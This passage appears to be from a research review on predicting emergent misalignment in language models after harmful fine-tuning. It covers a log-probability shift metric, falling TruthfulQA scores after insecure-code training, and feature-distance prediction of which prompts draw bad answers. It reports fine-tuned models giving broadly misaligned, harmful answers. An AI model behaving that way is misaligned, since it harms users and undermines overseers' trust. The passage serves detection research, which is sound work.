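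A finer measure can help when a small model rarely misbehaves. Haseeb and Tahir took pairs of fixed answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and computed

S = q(misaligned) − q(aligned)

where q is the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of an answer. They then compared S before and after fine-tuning. With medical advice, it rose by an average of 0.448 on the 50 pairs used to develop the method, so the misaligned answer's typical probability per token rose by a factor of about 1.57 relative to the aligned one. On ten other pairs the average rise was 0.29, and nine of the ten moved in the expected direction. Such a shift could be visible in a companion that hardly ever writes a misaligned answer itself.

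This experiment doesn't show that the shift comes first, because the fine-tuned models were already giving many misaligned answers. The team also selected the answer pairs from the output of one of the models it tested. A better check would be to measure S at successive checkpoints and see whether it predicts which runs later misbehave.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results allow a rough test of another candidate. After training on insecure code, some models did worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Scores fell in 13 combinations of model and seed, including both seeds of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while broader misalignment appeared in 7. Lower TruthfulQA scores might therefore look like an early sign of broader misalignment that small models can show.

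Only 5 of the 15 affected combinations had both lower truthfulness and broad misalignment. In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, truthfulness fell with one seed at 20 billion parameters and with one at 120 billion, but neither model became broadly misaligned. A researcher who took the smaller model's drop in truthfulness as a warning of broad misalignment in the larger one would have been wrong.

The most accurate predictions of harmful fine-tuning's effects so far come from measuring the model about to be fine-tuned, not a smaller one. Before any harmful training, Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training examples in the model's internal features. Prompts closer to the training examples drew worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is somewhat inflated because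 the team grouped similar prompts together and reported the layer that worked best. The method also predicts which prompts will draw bad answers, rather than how often the model will misbehave overall. Nobody has yet shown that distances measured in a companion predict the target's answers, but the models and datasets needed to test this are already public.
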